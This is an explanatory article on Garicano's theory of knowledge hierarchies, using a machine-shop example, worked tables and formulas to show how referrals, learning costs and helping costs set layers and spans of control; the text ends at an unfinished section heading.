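# Knowledge hierarchies: why firms pass hard problems upward, and what information technology and AI change

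## What is a knowledge hierarchy, and what problem does it address?

A knowledge hierarchy is an organisation in which workers pass problems they cannot solve up to people who can solve rarer or harder ones. Economists use the idea to explain why firms have layers of management, and how large each layer is. The formal theory dates from Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), and economists have since applied it to wages, trade, computers and, most recently, AI. The theory's central claim is that layers of management reduce how much workers have to learn, because most of them can ask the few people who know the answers to unusual problems instead of learning those answers themselves.

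In an imaginary machine shop that makes steel shafts, a machinist finds that each shaft bends slightly when she cuts a slot along it. She has seen bent shafts before, so she checks for a blunt cutter, a loose clamp or a misaligned machine, but finds none of these usual causes. She asks the foreman, who stops his own work, looks at the shaft and asks what she has tried. After a quarter of an hour, he can't explain it either. They take it to the shop's engineer, who has seen the same problem twice in ten years. The engineer explains that the supplier drew the bars cold, which left stresses in the steel, and that cutting a slot on one side releases them unevenly. She tells them to heat-treat the bars before cutting. The machinist goes back to making the shafts, which the engineer never does herself.

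The machinist is a *worker*, who spends her time producing and meets each problem first. The foreman and the engineer are *solvers*, who spend their time on problems others bring them; most firms would call them managers or senior experts. Passing an unsolved problem up a step is a *referral*. A *layer* is all the people at one level, who know how to solve the same range of problems, so the shop has three. The *span of control* is the number of people in one layer for each person in the layer above. If the shop employs twenty machinists, two foremen and one engineer, the span is ten for the foremen and two for the engineer. *Worker discretion* is the share of problems that workers solve without asking anyone, so it is 95 percent if the machinists solve nineteen problems in twenty themselves. Discretion in this sense depends more on knowledge than on permission. It directly affects the span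 of control, because machinists who ask less often leave a foreman time to help more of them.

### Rare knowledge and the cost of asking

In their survey of the field, *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) treat knowledge as the ability to solve the problems that come up in production. A person can use knowledge repeatedly without using it up, but it is in that person's head, and their time is limited. Most of the theory follows from combining these two facts.

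Suppose that learning to recognise and fix the bent shafts takes forty hours, and that each of the twenty machinists runs into the problem once a year. If they all learn the fix, training takes 800 hours, and each machinist uses it once a year. If only the engineer learns it, training takes forty hours, and she uses it twenty times a year. Learning to solve a rare problem is less wasteful when one person handles it for many others.

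The saving is partly offset because, twenty times a year, a machinist must explain the problem to the engineer and listen to the answer. If each conversation takes half an hour of her time, that adds up to only ten hours a year. But if every machinist met the problem once a day, over 250 working days, the engineer would face 5,000 requests a year and spend 2,500 hours answering them, more than most people work in a year. Teaching all twenty machinists would still take 800 hours, and would only have to be done once. It therefore makes sense for workers to learn to solve common problems themselves and to refer rare ones.

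That comparison did not depend on one problem being more difficult than the other. In the basic version of the theory, problems differ only in how often they turn up, although people naturally speak of hard problems going to the top, and Garicano's own summary has workers learning the "most common or easiest" problems. The *learning cost*, meaning the cost of learning to solve one more unit of problems, is the same for every problem and every person. The engineer has the same ability as the machinist but has learned different things, and her higher wage only compensates her for that learning. Later versions let people differ in ability, which changes the results on pay a good deal.

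How much a hierarchy can save also depends on *predictability*, or how concentrated problems are in a few common types. Machinists who make the same shaft all year face highly predictable problems, so a little training covers nearly all of them. Predictability is low in a repair shop that takes in whatever breaks, and economists call this kind of work complex production.

The *helping cost* is the share of a solver's time that one referral uses up. Solvers lose this time whether or not they know the answer, as the foreman lost a quarter of an hour on a problem he could not solve. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) explains that the two people have to discuss the problem, clarify it and check the details, often face to face, before either can tell whether the solver can help. *Division of Labor and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Klockmann,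 von Schenk and von Siemens, 2021), which reports a laboratory experiment based on the theory, also assumes that workers must ask around for help and that their requests disrupt production even if nobody can help.

Garicano counts all of this time against the person who answers. This is a simplification, since the machinist was also away from her machine. Klockmann and colleagues instead count it against every member of the group. The more important assumption is that explaining a solution takes less time than doing the work, because otherwise the engineer might as well make the shaft herself.

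The helping cost also explains why the firm has a foreman. The machinist could not have known beforehand that he would not solve this problem and that going straight to the engineer would save her time. If all twenty machinists took every puzzle to the engineer, the engineer would spend her days on simple problems such as loose clamps. Garicano and Prat argue that managers with rare knowledge need good people below them to protect them from the "dumb" questions that anyone else could deal with.

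### Why the right expert is hard to find

The machinist often cannot tell in advance whom to ask, because much of what people know at work is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that nobody can write down as rules. The engineer, for example, cannot list everything she would recognise if she saw it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the notion widely known with *The Tacit Dimension* in 1966. Garicano used it to argue that if production know-how resides in individuals, then finding out whether someone has the solution "inevitably involves asking that person", and asking takes time.

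The person with the problem is no better placed. As Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg say, workers "don't know what they don't know". The machinist brought the foreman a bent shaft without knowing that residual stress was the cause. If she had been able to name the cause, she would have been most of the way to fixing the problem.

Medicine has the same difficulty. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, ask why most pediatricians do not specialise in one childhood disease, although they would learn more about it if they did. They answer that parents often do not know what is wrong with their child, so if every pediatrician were a narrow specialist, a family would have to visit several to get adequate care. Specialists exist for diseases that take extensive knowledge to detect and treat, such as liver disease and cancer. A family typically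 reaches one through a general pediatrician, who in this respect does what the foreman does.

When a householder's kitchen sockets go dead, the problem is clearly electrical and anyone can look up an electrician, so no hierarchy is necessary. Garicano and Prat point out that doctors and lawyers also sell specialised knowledge on the market, so the gains from specialising cannot by themselves explain why firms have layers. Those gains call for a hierarchy when it is also hard to sort problems in advance. If most problems at work are easy to sort, we should expect the theory to explain rather little.

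People can usually describe a problem roughly but not exactly, as when a salesman tells an engineer about a client's trouble. Crémer, Garicano and Prat studied such cases in 2007 by asking what vocabulary the two should share. As Garicano and Prat summarise the result, a good vocabulary has precise words for frequent events and vague words for unusual ones. This fits the theory of knowledge hierarchies rather well, since the rare problems, which are the ones worth referring, are also the ones people have the least precise words for. Where people can write knowledge down, they may not need to talk at all. *Knowledge, Communication, and Organizational Capabilities* makes the general point that how people in an organisation communicate depends on how far they can codify what they know.

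Even when the label is clear, the expert may not be any good. *Matching problems with expertise in firms and markets* (2011) describes a trade-off between the two. A market keeps experts more steadily busy because they can take work from anyone, but a firm has better information about their quality, so it is better at getting each problem to the right person. A machinist knows more about her foreman's ability than a householder knows about that of an expert hired on the market.

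### Where the idea came from

Managers described the practice long before economists modelled it. It is usually called *management by exception*, meaning that subordinates handle routine cases and only unusual ones reach managers. Frederick Winslow Taylor (1911), in *Shop Management*, called it the "exception principle". Taylor, an engineer who made his name by timing and standardising factory work, complained of managers "fairly swamped" by letters and reports, each of which they felt obliged to initial. He wanted an assistant to go through condensed reports first and mark whatever was unusually good or bad. The manager would then have time for broad policy and for studying "the character and fitness of the important men under him". Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his own job similarly in 1924, in a passage quoted by Garicano and Prat. He said he worked hard, but "on exceptions",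 and that routine details never reached him.

An important difference between Taylor's version and the economists' is who finds the exceptions. Taylor's exceptions are departures from an average, which an assistant finds in the figures, and he wanted as much of the brain work as possible done in a planning department. In a knowledge hierarchy, the worker finds an exception when she fails to solve a problem. She has to know a good deal to be useful, and economists use the theory partly to work out how much she should know.

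Accounts of the idea's origins in economics usually start with Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that the knowledge an economy relies on exists only in scattered pieces, in the minds of separate people. He gives the example of a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty tramp steamers. The shipper's knowledge is valuable but soon out of date, and no planning board could gather it through statistics. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn what he needed to know about the rest of the economy from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise on it, even if they never learn why it is scarce.

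Hayek's argument in some ways points away from a theory of hierarchy, because his man on the spot knows things that his superiors do not. The machinist lacks knowledge that her superior has, and she cannot learn about stresses in cold-drawn steel from prices. Hayek did touch on her situation. He allowed that a body of chosen experts might best command scientific knowledge, but he remarked that this merely shifts the difficulty to "the problem of selecting the experts" and did not pursue it further. Garicano took up a similar question 55 years later.

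Becker and Murphy argued in a 1992 paper that, in modern economies, specialisation is more often limited by the cost of coordinating specialists than by the size of the market, the limit Adam Smith had identified. Misunderstandings, shirking and hold-ups all tend to grow with the number of specialists who depend on one another. Becker and Murphy also pointed out that people decide whether to acquire specialised knowledge, and will acquire less if coordination is so costly that they can seldom use it. They thought Hayek must have been aware of this but had not stressed it. Their basic model, however, has no hierarchy. The coordination cost per person simply rises with the size of the team, all tasks are equally difficult, and every member takes an equal share of them.

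Harold Demsetz, an economist of the firm, had already come closer to describing a hierarchy in 1988, in a passage that Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg regard as the best expression of the idea. He argued that people whose work depends on knowledge they lack must take directions from people who have it. "Direction substitutes for education", he wrote. For example, the machinist can follow the engineer's instruction to heat-treat the bars without taking a course in metallurgy.

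### What earlier economics had taken for granted

Most economic models leave out who knows what and who asks whom. They start from a production function, a rule that turns total quantities of labour and capital into output. The models that did include managers captured only part of what was missing. In Robert Lucas's 1978 model, a talented manager raises the output of a workforce of interchangeable people. Sherwin Rosen's 1982 model gave workers different skills but let those skills add up, so a manager would be equally happy with a few good workers or a larger number of poor ones. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg object that knowledge does not add up like that. If one worker does not know how to program a robot, ten workers who know the same things will fail too.

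Organisational economics, meanwhile, had focused mostly on incentives. Contract theory studies how to motivate people whose aims differ from their employer's. According to Garicano and Prat, contract theorists typically look for the best contract while holding fixed people's roles, the information they see, and their relations with each other. One line of work on hierarchy likewise had managers at each level monitoring the people below. These models don't include people who lack the knowledge to solve a problem.

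Team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s, came closer. The people in its models share a goal but observe different things. It can even represent a form of management by exception, in which everyone works alone until somebody notices something abnormal and calls an emergency meeting. In Garicano and Prat's view, however, it lacked any account of what information costs. Economists could use it to show that one arrangement of information would be more useful than another, but they had to take the cost of each from outside the theory. Several economists began to account for these costs in the 1990s, most of them by studying how long a group of people takes to process a mass of data.

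Garicano focused instead on the cost of knowledge, and left open nearly everything the older models had fixed. In his model, a firm can divide its people into any number of groups. It chooses what each group learns, how its members split their time between producing and helping, and the order in which people turn to other groups for help. The firm makes these choices to maximize output per person, net of the cost of learning. The model doesn't assume managers or ranks, but they emerge in the solution provided that matching problems with the people who can solve them is costly.

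## Why does passing hard problems up beat other arrangements?

A machinist who works alone, with nobody to ask, provides a baseline for measuring what a hierarchy adds. She takes on one job a day, and each job involves one problem. She finishes the job if she knows the fix and otherwise loses the day's work. The problems come in nine types, which turn up in 40, 25, 15, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 percent of jobs. The most common is a blunt cutter, the third most common is a loose clamp, the fourth is a misaligned machine, and one of the two rarest is the bar with stresses in it. Learning each fix uses up the equivalent of 0.06 of a finished job per day, spread over her working life.

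Learning to deal with blunt cutters lets her finish an extra 0.40 of a job a day, which is well worth the effort. The fourth fix adds 0.08 and is still worth learning, but the fifth would add only 0.05, so she stops at four. She finishes 88 percent of her jobs. Learning the four fixes takes the equivalent of 0.24 jobs a day, which leaves her with a net output of 0.64 jobs a day.

Garicano's model has a continuous range of problems instead of nine types. The problems are numbered upward from 0, starting with the most common. Problem z has frequency f(z), and F(z) is the share of jobs whose problems lie between 0 and z. Someone who learns the problems from 0 to z nets F(z) − cz, where c is the learning cost. She does best to keep learning until f(z) = c, when the chance of meeting the next problem has fallen to the cost of learning it.

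### What the firm can choose

A firm with many people has more choices. In symbols, they are, for each group i:

- βᵢ, the group's share of all the firm's people
- Aᵢ, its knowledge set, meaning the problems that each member learns to solve
- pᵢ, the fraction of their time that members spend producing instead of answering questions
- a list of whom they ask, in order, starting with themselves

A job succeeds if anyone on the list knows the answer. Output per head, net of learning, is therefore

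y = Σ βᵢ [ pᵢ · F(Kᵢ) − c · |Aᵢ| ]

where Kᵢ is everything that the groups on the list know between them, F(Kᵢ) is the chance that a problem falls within it, and |Aᵢ| is the amount each member learns. The firm also has to find the time for answering. If Qᵢ questions per head of the whole firm reach group i, and each takes up a share h of someone's time, then βᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = hQᵢ. A question reaches a group only after everyone earlier on the list has failed to answer it.

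These choices allow many arrangements besides a hierarchy. Everyone could work alone, or colleagues could help each other part-time. Workers could even learn to solve the rare problems and leave the common ones to a manager.

Suppose each question in the machine shop takes half a day of a solver's time, so h is 0.5. If 100 machinists learn only the three most common fixes, they refer 20 jobs a day, which keeps ten solvers fully busy. The table compares this with everyone working alone, and with a version that adds one expert at the top.

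| Arrangement | People | Jobs finished per day | Learning cost per day | Net jobs per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone and knows 4 fixes | 110 | 96.8 | 26.4 | 0.640 |
| 100 workers know 3 fixes, 10 solvers know the other 6 | 110 | 100 | 21.6 | 0.713 |
| 100 workers know 3 fixes, 10 solvers know 4, 1 expert knows the last 2 | 111 | 100 | 20.5 | 0.716 |

The hierarchy takes on ten fewer jobs a day because ten people have stopped producing, but it finishes more jobs and has a lower total learning cost. The machinists learn one fewer fix than they would alone, while the solvers learn fixes needed only once in a hundred jobs, which would not be worth learning for someone working alone. Garicano and Prat explain why using a team of one solver and n workers. The solver meets each problem n times as often as any one worker does, so she should learn rarer and rarer problems until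 n · f(z) = c, where f(z) is how often problem z occurs and c is the cost of learning to solve it. With ten workers per solver, learning to solve a problem that occurs in 1% of jobs adds 0.10 of a job a day, which exceeds the learning cost of 0.06.

The expert in the last row adds much less. She spares ten solvers from learning two fixes each, but the firm gives up one more person's time.

### Four results

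Garicano proved four things about the best arrangement, one of which is that everybody either produces full-time or solves problems full-time. Suppose two engineers each produce in the morning and answer questions in the afternoon. The firm loses nothing if one produces all day and the other answers questions all day. The engineer who produces is then much like someone with an expensive education working alone, and the firm can compare her net output with the net output per person of the machinists and their solvers. Doubling every group doubles output, so whichever arrangement is better stays better at any scale, and the firm should move everyone into it. If the team is better, nobody with an engineer's training should be producing. Garicano and Prat make the same point about a single manager, who should spend every hour of the day helping if the first hour is worthwhile.

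This argument assumes that the firm can make its groups any size it likes, which a small shop can't do. With four machinists who refer one job in five, a solver would sit idle for more than half the day. Groups are also small in the experiment by Klockmann and colleagues, with only three members each. Each member can learn to solve either common or rare problems, and chooses whether to be a worker or a manager. Leaving aside the cost of asking, a manager is worth having only if common problems make up no more than two-thirds of the total. For example, if each worker faces seven common problems and five rare ones, a manager solves ten rare problems for two colleagues but would solve only seven common ones as a third worker. If the split is nine to three, she solves six as a manager and nine as a worker, so all three should be workers.

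Garicano also shows that the knowledge of different layers doesn't overlap. A machinist brings the foreman only the problems she can't solve. If he has also learned to solve the ones she can, he never uses that knowledge, and the firm could have saved the cost of his learning it. Within a layer, everyone knows the same things, because each person has to deal with whatever problems come along.

The third result is that workers learn the most common problems, and each layer above learns rarer ones. The proof works by swapping knowledge between layers. If the machinists can fix misaligned machines, which affect 8 percent of jobs, and the solvers can fix loose clamps, which affect 15 percent, the machinists refer 27 jobs a day instead of 20, and the firm needs 13.5 solvers for every 100 machinists. When the two groups swap these fixes, each person still learns the same number of things and the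 firm can still solve every problem, but the machinists refer seven fewer jobs a day. That frees 3.5 people to produce and raises net output per head from 0.680 to 0.713. The firm can keep making such swaps until no layer knows a problem more common than one known to the layer below.

In the laboratory version, the reverse arrangement has two workers who know the rare problems and a manager who knows the common ones. This is always less efficient than having all three work alone, each knowing the common problems, because the manager can't keep up with the common problems of two people. Klockmann and colleagues saw participants end up in this arrangement in only 0.18 percent of cases.

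Finally, each layer is smaller than the one below, because it only receives problems that the layers below failed to solve, and each question takes the same time. In the machine shop, 100 jobs a day lead to 20 questions for the solvers and two for the expert, which gives layers of 100, ten and one. (The next section gives the general formulas.) *Coase Meets Bellman* (2019) reaches the same shape by dynamic programming, a method that breaks a long chain of decisions into single steps. There, a layer's size depends on how many problems it learns to solve, not on the hours it spends answering questions. Each layer learns until one more problem would cost as much to learn as to pass on.

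The pyramid depends partly on the assumption that exceptional problems take no longer to explain than ordinary ones, which seems doubtful for many kinds of work. If ten of the 20 referred jobs went on to the experts, and each job took more than a day to discuss, the firm would need more than ten experts to serve ten solvers. Employing them could still be worthwhile, because each expert would rescue almost one job a day.

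All four results describe what a firm would do if it had already worked out the best arrangement. Klockmann and colleagues tested whether people find that arrangement on their own. Their groups played twenty rounds, could not talk, and shared the proceeds equally. In the first round, 93 percent of groups had no sensible arrangement. By the last round, 64 percent had a manager and two workers when that was best, and 71 percent had three workers when that was best. Groups that settled on the wrong arrangement tended to keep it, and more than half of their members seemed satisfied with the outcome. Owners of real firms can assign roles, which removes the difficulty of coordinating, but they face far more kinds of problem than the two in the experiment.

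### Rare problems and hard problems

So far problems have differed in how often they occur. In the other reading of the model, they are all equally common, but some take longer to learn. The first two results and the fourth still hold, because none of them depends on what makes a problem unusual. The swapping argument changes, because if the machinists give up a hard problem and learn an equally common easy one, they ask as many questions as before and the solvers save no time.

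The gain comes instead from reducing the time spent on learning. Suppose the easy fix takes 40 hours to learn and the hard one takes 100. If 100 machinists learn the hard fix and ten solvers learn the easy one, training takes 10,400 hours. If the machinists learn the easy fix and the solvers learn the hard one, it takes 5,000. Training time falls only because there are more machinists than solvers, so the proof now has to include the firm's pyramid shape as a step, whereas the original swap saved time whatever the size of the groups.

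The two readings can be combined by considering how often a problem turns up for each hour spent learning it. In the 100 hours a machinist would spend learning one hard problem, she could learn two easy ones and half of a third, and so ask fewer questions. A common problem may therefore belong near the top if it is very hard to learn, while workers may be the right people to handle a rare one that they can learn in five minutes.

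### When solvers must also know the workers' job

The result that no two layers share knowledge is probably the least realistic of the four. It implies that the engineer understands residual stress but can't recognise a blunt cutter. In many trades the rare fixes build on the common ones, and a solver has to rule out ordinary causes before looking for unusual ones. Economists therefore often use a variant in which each layer must know everything the layers below know, and more. Garicano and Prat use it in their own simple version of the model.

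Workers still learn the common problems in this variant, but it limits how many layers a firm can have. Each solver can answer 1/h questions a day, which is two in the machine shop, so a new layer can rescue at most two jobs a day for each of its members. Without overlap, the members of a new top layer only have to learn the problems they add. If each further stretch of learning solves the same fraction of the remaining problems, as it does under the exponential distribution that many later models use, then another layer is always worth adding if the previous one was. The number of layers is then limited only because a firm can't employ a hundredth of an expert. With overlap, the learning cost grows with every layer while the benefit does not, so eventually another layer isn't worth adding.

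The machine shop is almost exactly at that point. If the solvers must know all the machinists' fixes and the expert must know all nine, the shop nets 0.6960 jobs per head with an expert and 0.6964 without one, so it should do without her.

### What a question costs

Garicano and Prat assume, "for notational simplicity", that a question takes up only the time of the person who answers it. This can make a hierarchy look considerably more profitable than it is. Suppose a machinist also loses half a day each time she asks. The best arrangement then has the machinists learn four fixes instead of three and nets 0.65 jobs per head, barely more than the 0.64 they would get working alone. Estimates of what layers save should therefore count both people's time.

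The order of asking matters because of the assumption that a fruitless question takes as long as a successful one. If a foreman could say at once that he had no idea, a machinist could try everybody in the building without wasting time, and the firm would have no reason to send her to the foreman before the engineer. Workers would still learn the common problems, since answering a question would still take up somebody's time. But they would take other problems directly to specialists, who would have no ranks among them. If instead the foreman takes longer over the problems he can't solve, perhaps because he keeps trying, then middle layers use more time than in the model and the firm should have fewer of them.

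### When workers can recognise what they cannot solve

The model also assumes that a worker learns nothing about a problem by failing to solve it, although even a crude description would help. Garicano and Prat calculate how much it would help the salesman and the engineer. Suppose the salesman has only two words for describing problems. If all problems are equally likely and diagnosis takes longer the more problems a word covers, each word should cover half of them, which halves the engineer's diagnosis time.

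Carmona and Laohakunakorn (2024), in *Improving the Organization of Knowledge in Production by Screening Problems*, extended Garicano's model by letting people learn to screen problems, which means identifying them without being able to solve them. Learning to screen is costly and screening takes time, but an identified problem can go directly to someone who knows the answer. This can raise output because nobody in between spends time on the problem and because solvers need to know fewer things.

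The best arrangement depends on the cost of screening. If learning to identify a problem costs as much as learning to solve it, the original hierarchy remains the best, because workers gain nothing by learning only to identify it. If screening costs little enough, workers learn to identify every problem that neither they nor the top managers can solve, and send each one directly to the right specialist. They send any problem they don't recognise to the top managers, who handle the rarest problems, so workers don't need to learn to identify those. For costs in between, Carmona and Laohakunakorn found by computation that the best organisation is a mixture of the two.

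Screening is worthwhile only if the cost of learning it is quite low, because many workers must learn it to save the time of a few solvers. In the machine shop, suppose the machinists learn to recognise a misaligned machine but not to fix it. They send the eight misalignment jobs a day to four specialists who know only that fix, and the other twelve jobs to six solvers who know the remaining five fixes. The firm no longer needs its expert, and the solvers have less to learn, but 100 machinists have had to learn to recognise the problem. Even if recognising it takes no time, the change is worthwhile only if learning to recognise it costs less than about a fifth as much as learning to fix it.

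This revises Garicano's result mainly in the middle of the organisation. Workers still learn the common problems, and the people at the top still learn the rarest. But the middle layers are now more like departments side by side, whereas in the original model every difficult problem has to pass up through them in order. The foreman also no longer protects the engineer from simple questions, because the machinists do that themselves.

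A trade therefore keeps less of the ladder when its problems are much easier to recognise than to solve. A general practitioner can often recognise appendicitis without being able to operate, so the patient can go directly to a surgeon. With the bent shafts, the hard part was working out the cause, and heat-treating the bars was routine once the engineer had identified it.

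## What sets the size of each layer and the flow of referrals?

The layers of 100, ten and one in the machine shop came from a particular list of nine problems. To see how layers change when asking or learning becomes cheaper, economists usually replace such a list with a smooth curve, the exponential distribution. Someone who has learned the problems from 0 to z can then solve a share

F(z) = 1 − e^(−λz)

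of all jobs, where λ is predictability and e is the constant 2.718. If λ is 1, one unit of learning leaves 37 percent of jobs unsolved, two units leave 14 percent, and three leave 5 percent. Each further unit solves 63 percent of whatever was left. If λ is 2, problems are more concentrated among the common ones, and a single unit leaves only 14 percent.

This constant proportion simplifies the algebra. The foreman's first unit of learning solves 63 percent of the problems that reach him, and the engineer's first unit solves 63 percent of the problems he passes up to her. Every layer of solvers therefore faces the same choice about how much to learn. Real problems are unlikely to follow such a regular pattern, and the results on the number of layers depend on this assumption more than the other results do.

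### How much each layer learns

Let K be the full cost of one referral, including the time and learning of everyone who deals with it until somebody finds the answer. A worker takes on one job a day. Learning a little more costs her c per unit and prevents λe^(−λz) referrals a day per unit, each of which would have cost K. She should stop learning when the two are equal:

c = λe^(−λz) · K

A solver makes the same comparison, but she sees 1/h problems a day instead of one, so she uses each piece of knowledge 1/h times as often. She therefore learns more, until the share of problems she passes on is only h times the worker's share. Because she sees 1/h times as many problems, she refers as many a day as a worker does. Every solver can also answer 1/h questions a day, so the span of control s is the same at every level.

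It remains to find s. With equal spans, the layers have sizes in the proportions 1, 1/s, 1/s² and so on, which means that a share 1 − 1/s of all the people produce. A wider span puts more people into production, but they then have to learn more so that they don't swamp the solvers. Adding up output and subtracting the cost of learning gives the net output per head:

y = 1 − 1/s − (c/λ) · [ln(hs) − (ln h)/s]

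Here ln is the natural logarithm. Net output is highest where a slightly wider span would no longer change it, which is where s = λ/c − ln h. (Since h is a fraction, ln h is negative, and subtracting it makes the span larger.) The rest follows:

- Span of control: s = λ/c − ln h
- Range of problems each worker learns: (1/λ) ln(hs)
- Range of problems each solver learns: (1/λ) ln s
- Share of problems that workers refer: 1/(hs)
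- Net output per head: 1 − (c/λ)(1 + ln(hs))

Suppose that λ is 1, that learning one unit of problems reduces net output by a tenth of a finished job per day (c = 0.1), and that a referral takes up three-tenths of a solver's day (h = 0.3). The span is then 10 + 1.2, or about 11.2. Each worker learns 1.21 units and can solve 70 percent of her problems. Each solver learns twice as much, 2.42 units, and solves 91 percent of the problems that reach her. Net output is 0.78 jobs per head. People working alone would each learn 2.30 units and solve 90 percent of their problems, but their net output would be only 0.67. The hierarchy finishes almost every job, even though most people in it learn only about half as much as they would working alone.

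With 1,000 workers, the daily flow of problems looks like this:

| Layer | People | Problems received | Solved | Passed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 702 | 298 |
| First solvers | 89 | 298 | 271 | 27 |
| Second solvers | 8.0 | 26.6 | 24.2 | 2.4 |
| Third solvers | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

In this example K is about a third of a finished job. That is well below the value of a job that gets finished because of a referral, so asking is worthwhile. The advantage shrinks as explaining takes longer and disappears when h reaches 1, where the formulas give the same 0.67 that people would net alone.

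Workers learn something only if hs is greater than 1. Otherwise the formula for their range gives a negative number, which means even the most common problem isn't worth teaching them. At the learning cost in the example, this happens when a referral takes less than about 8 percent of a solver's day, or roughly 40 minutes out of eight hours. Workers then refer every problem and carry out the instructions they get back, so the span at the bottom is the number of questions a solver can answer, 1/h.

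### Cheaper communication and cheaper learning

The table shows the effect of halving the helping cost or the learning cost. Its "layers consulted" column gives the average number of solver layers a job reaches, counting zero for jobs that workers finish themselves.

| Case (λ = 1) | Span | Solved by workers | Layers consulted per job | Net output per head | Net output working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
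| c = 0.1, h = 0.3 | 11.2 | 70% | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Cheaper communication: h = 0.15 | 11.9 | 44% | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Cheaper learning: c = 0.05 | 21.2 | 84% | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Halving the time a question takes barely changes the span. Each solver can answer twice as many questions, but workers ask nearly twice as often. Avoiding a question now saves only half as much of a solver's time, so each worker learns 0.58 units instead of 1.21. Solvers learn slightly more, because each uses what she knows more often.

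Cheaper learning also widens the span, because workers know more and ask fewer questions. A solver can still answer only 3.3 questions a day, but that is now enough to support 21 workers instead of 11. Solvers learn more too.

Cheaper communication and cheaper learning therefore both widen spans, but the first reduces worker discretion and the second increases it. A researcher can distinguish them in a real firm by looking at what workers decide for themselves as well as how many people report to each manager. A later section covers the studies that have tried this. Cheaper communication may also widen spans too little to notice, since halving its cost here added less than one person to an average team.

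The two changes have opposite effects on the value of a hierarchy. In the original case, a hierarchy adds 0.11 jobs per person to what people could net alone. Easier communication raises this gain to 0.17, while easier learning lowers it to 0.06, even though total output rises in both cases. If learning took no effort, everyone would know everything and nobody would need to ask for help.

The knowledge gap between solvers and workers depends on the cost of asking, h, but not on the cost of learning, c. A solver learns (1/λ) ln(1/h) units more than a worker, so halving h widens the gap from 1.20 to 1.90 units, while halving c leaves it at 1.20. The gap affects who is better off only when people differ in ability, as the next section explains.

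More predictable problems affect the hierarchy much as a lower cost of learning does. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg point out that only the ratio c/λ matters in the exponential case, so doubling λ has the same effect on spans, discretion and output as halving c. Workers solve 84 percent of their problems either way, but they learn different amounts. Halving c leads them to learn 1.85 units instead of 1.21, while doubling λ means they need only 0.93, because common problems make up more of the total.

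If production becomes more complex instead and λ falls to 0.5, workers learn about as much as at the start but can solve only 46 percent of their problems. The span falls to 6.2 and net output to 0.68. Net output would be only 0.48 if people worked alone, so the hierarchy now adds 0.20 jobs per head. A repair shop should therefore have smaller teams and more referrals than a factory making one kind of shaft, and gain more from having experts on hand.

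### Does cheaper communication make firms faster, or taller?

When each question takes less time, workers send more problems up, so whether problems get solved sooner depends on what causes the delay.

On average, a job passes through 1/[h(s − 1)] layers of solvers. When h falls, this number rises as long as the span is greater than 2, as it probably is in nearly every firm. In the example it rises from 0.33 to 0.61. Each consultation takes half as long, though, so the average time that solvers spend on a job falls slightly, from 0.098 to 0.092 of a day. If solvers are always free when needed, jobs get finished a little sooner. If each referral also involves waiting for a solver, a wait of about ten minutes in an eight-hour day is enough to make the average job slower than before, and that is not a long wait for a busy manager. The model has no queues, so it doesn't show which case is more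 likely.

Easier communication could also add or remove layers, because it has two opposing effects. Workers learn less when help is easier to get, which leaves more for the solvers to cover. But each solver learns more, so each layer covers a wider range. To solve 999 jobs in 1,000, the firm in the example needs about 2.4 layers of solvers before helping becomes easier and 2.6 after. The number of layers would fall only if the firm insisted on solving all but one job in several hundred billion. When spans are wide, easier communication therefore almost certainly adds layers. Easier learning removes them, because workers and solvers both cover more.

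### Where the hierarchy stops

Each layer solves the same share of the problems that reach it, so if one layer is worth adding, the next always is too. The hierarchy stops only because a layer needs at least one whole person. In the firm of 1,000 workers, a fourth layer of solvers would need 0.06 of a person.

Without that limit, the theory can't explain why large and small firms have different structures, because the best arrangement for a thousand people would be a scaled-down copy of the best one for a million. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call this "clearly an unappealing feature", since it implies that a corner shop would use the same organisation as Walmart, but only for a few minutes.

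*Lecture 2*, Rossi-Hansberg's slides for a Princeton course, describes the remedy that he and Lorenzo Caliendo proposed in 2012. They require every firm to have exactly one person at the top. Her time is fixed, so a growing firm must limit the questions that reach her.

With the costs from the first example (c = 0.1 and h = 0.3), a firm with one boss and no other solvers does best with about 12 workers. They solve 72 percent of their problems themselves, and the firm nets 0.770 jobs per head. If it hires more workers, it has to teach all of them more, or they will bring the boss more questions than she can answer. At 23 workers, they have to solve 86 percent themselves, and net output per head has fallen to 0.754. At 24 workers, the firm does better if it appoints three foremen. The workers then need to solve only 58 percent of their problems, because they can ask the foremen about the rest.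 Net output per head peaks again, at 0.778, when the firm has about 135 workers and 12 foremen.

Caliendo and Rossi-Hansberg proved that this pattern holds generally when problems are exponentially distributed. With a fixed number of layers, the average cost of output first falls and then rises as the firm grows. Each added layer lowers the minimum average cost and raises the output at which the firm reaches it. When a firm grows without adding a layer, it teaches and pays everyone more. If it adds a layer, knowledge and pay fall in all the existing layers, because teaching one new expert costs less than teaching a hundred workers a few more things.

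In the one-boss model, the cost of producing one more unit rises as a firm grows with the same number of layers, then drops when it adds a layer. A small increase in demand can therefore lead a firm to add a layer, produce much more and cut its price.

Rossi-Hansberg chose values that make the model match US data for 2002, including the average size of firms (about 45 people) and the share of employees who work in education. The results were h = 0.26 and c/λ = 0.225. This model measures the cost of learning in working time; converted into output, the cost is about 0.16 in the units of the formulas above. With these values, the formulas give a span of about 7.5 and workers who solve a little under half of their problems. The values were fitted to totals for the whole economy, not measured from how long anyone spends answering questions, but they suggest that the range of costs in the examples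 isn't absurd.

They also satisfy c/λ ≤ h/(1 − h), the condition that ensures everyone learns something in this version. For h = 0.26, the limit on c/λ is 0.35.

### A top layer without whole numbers

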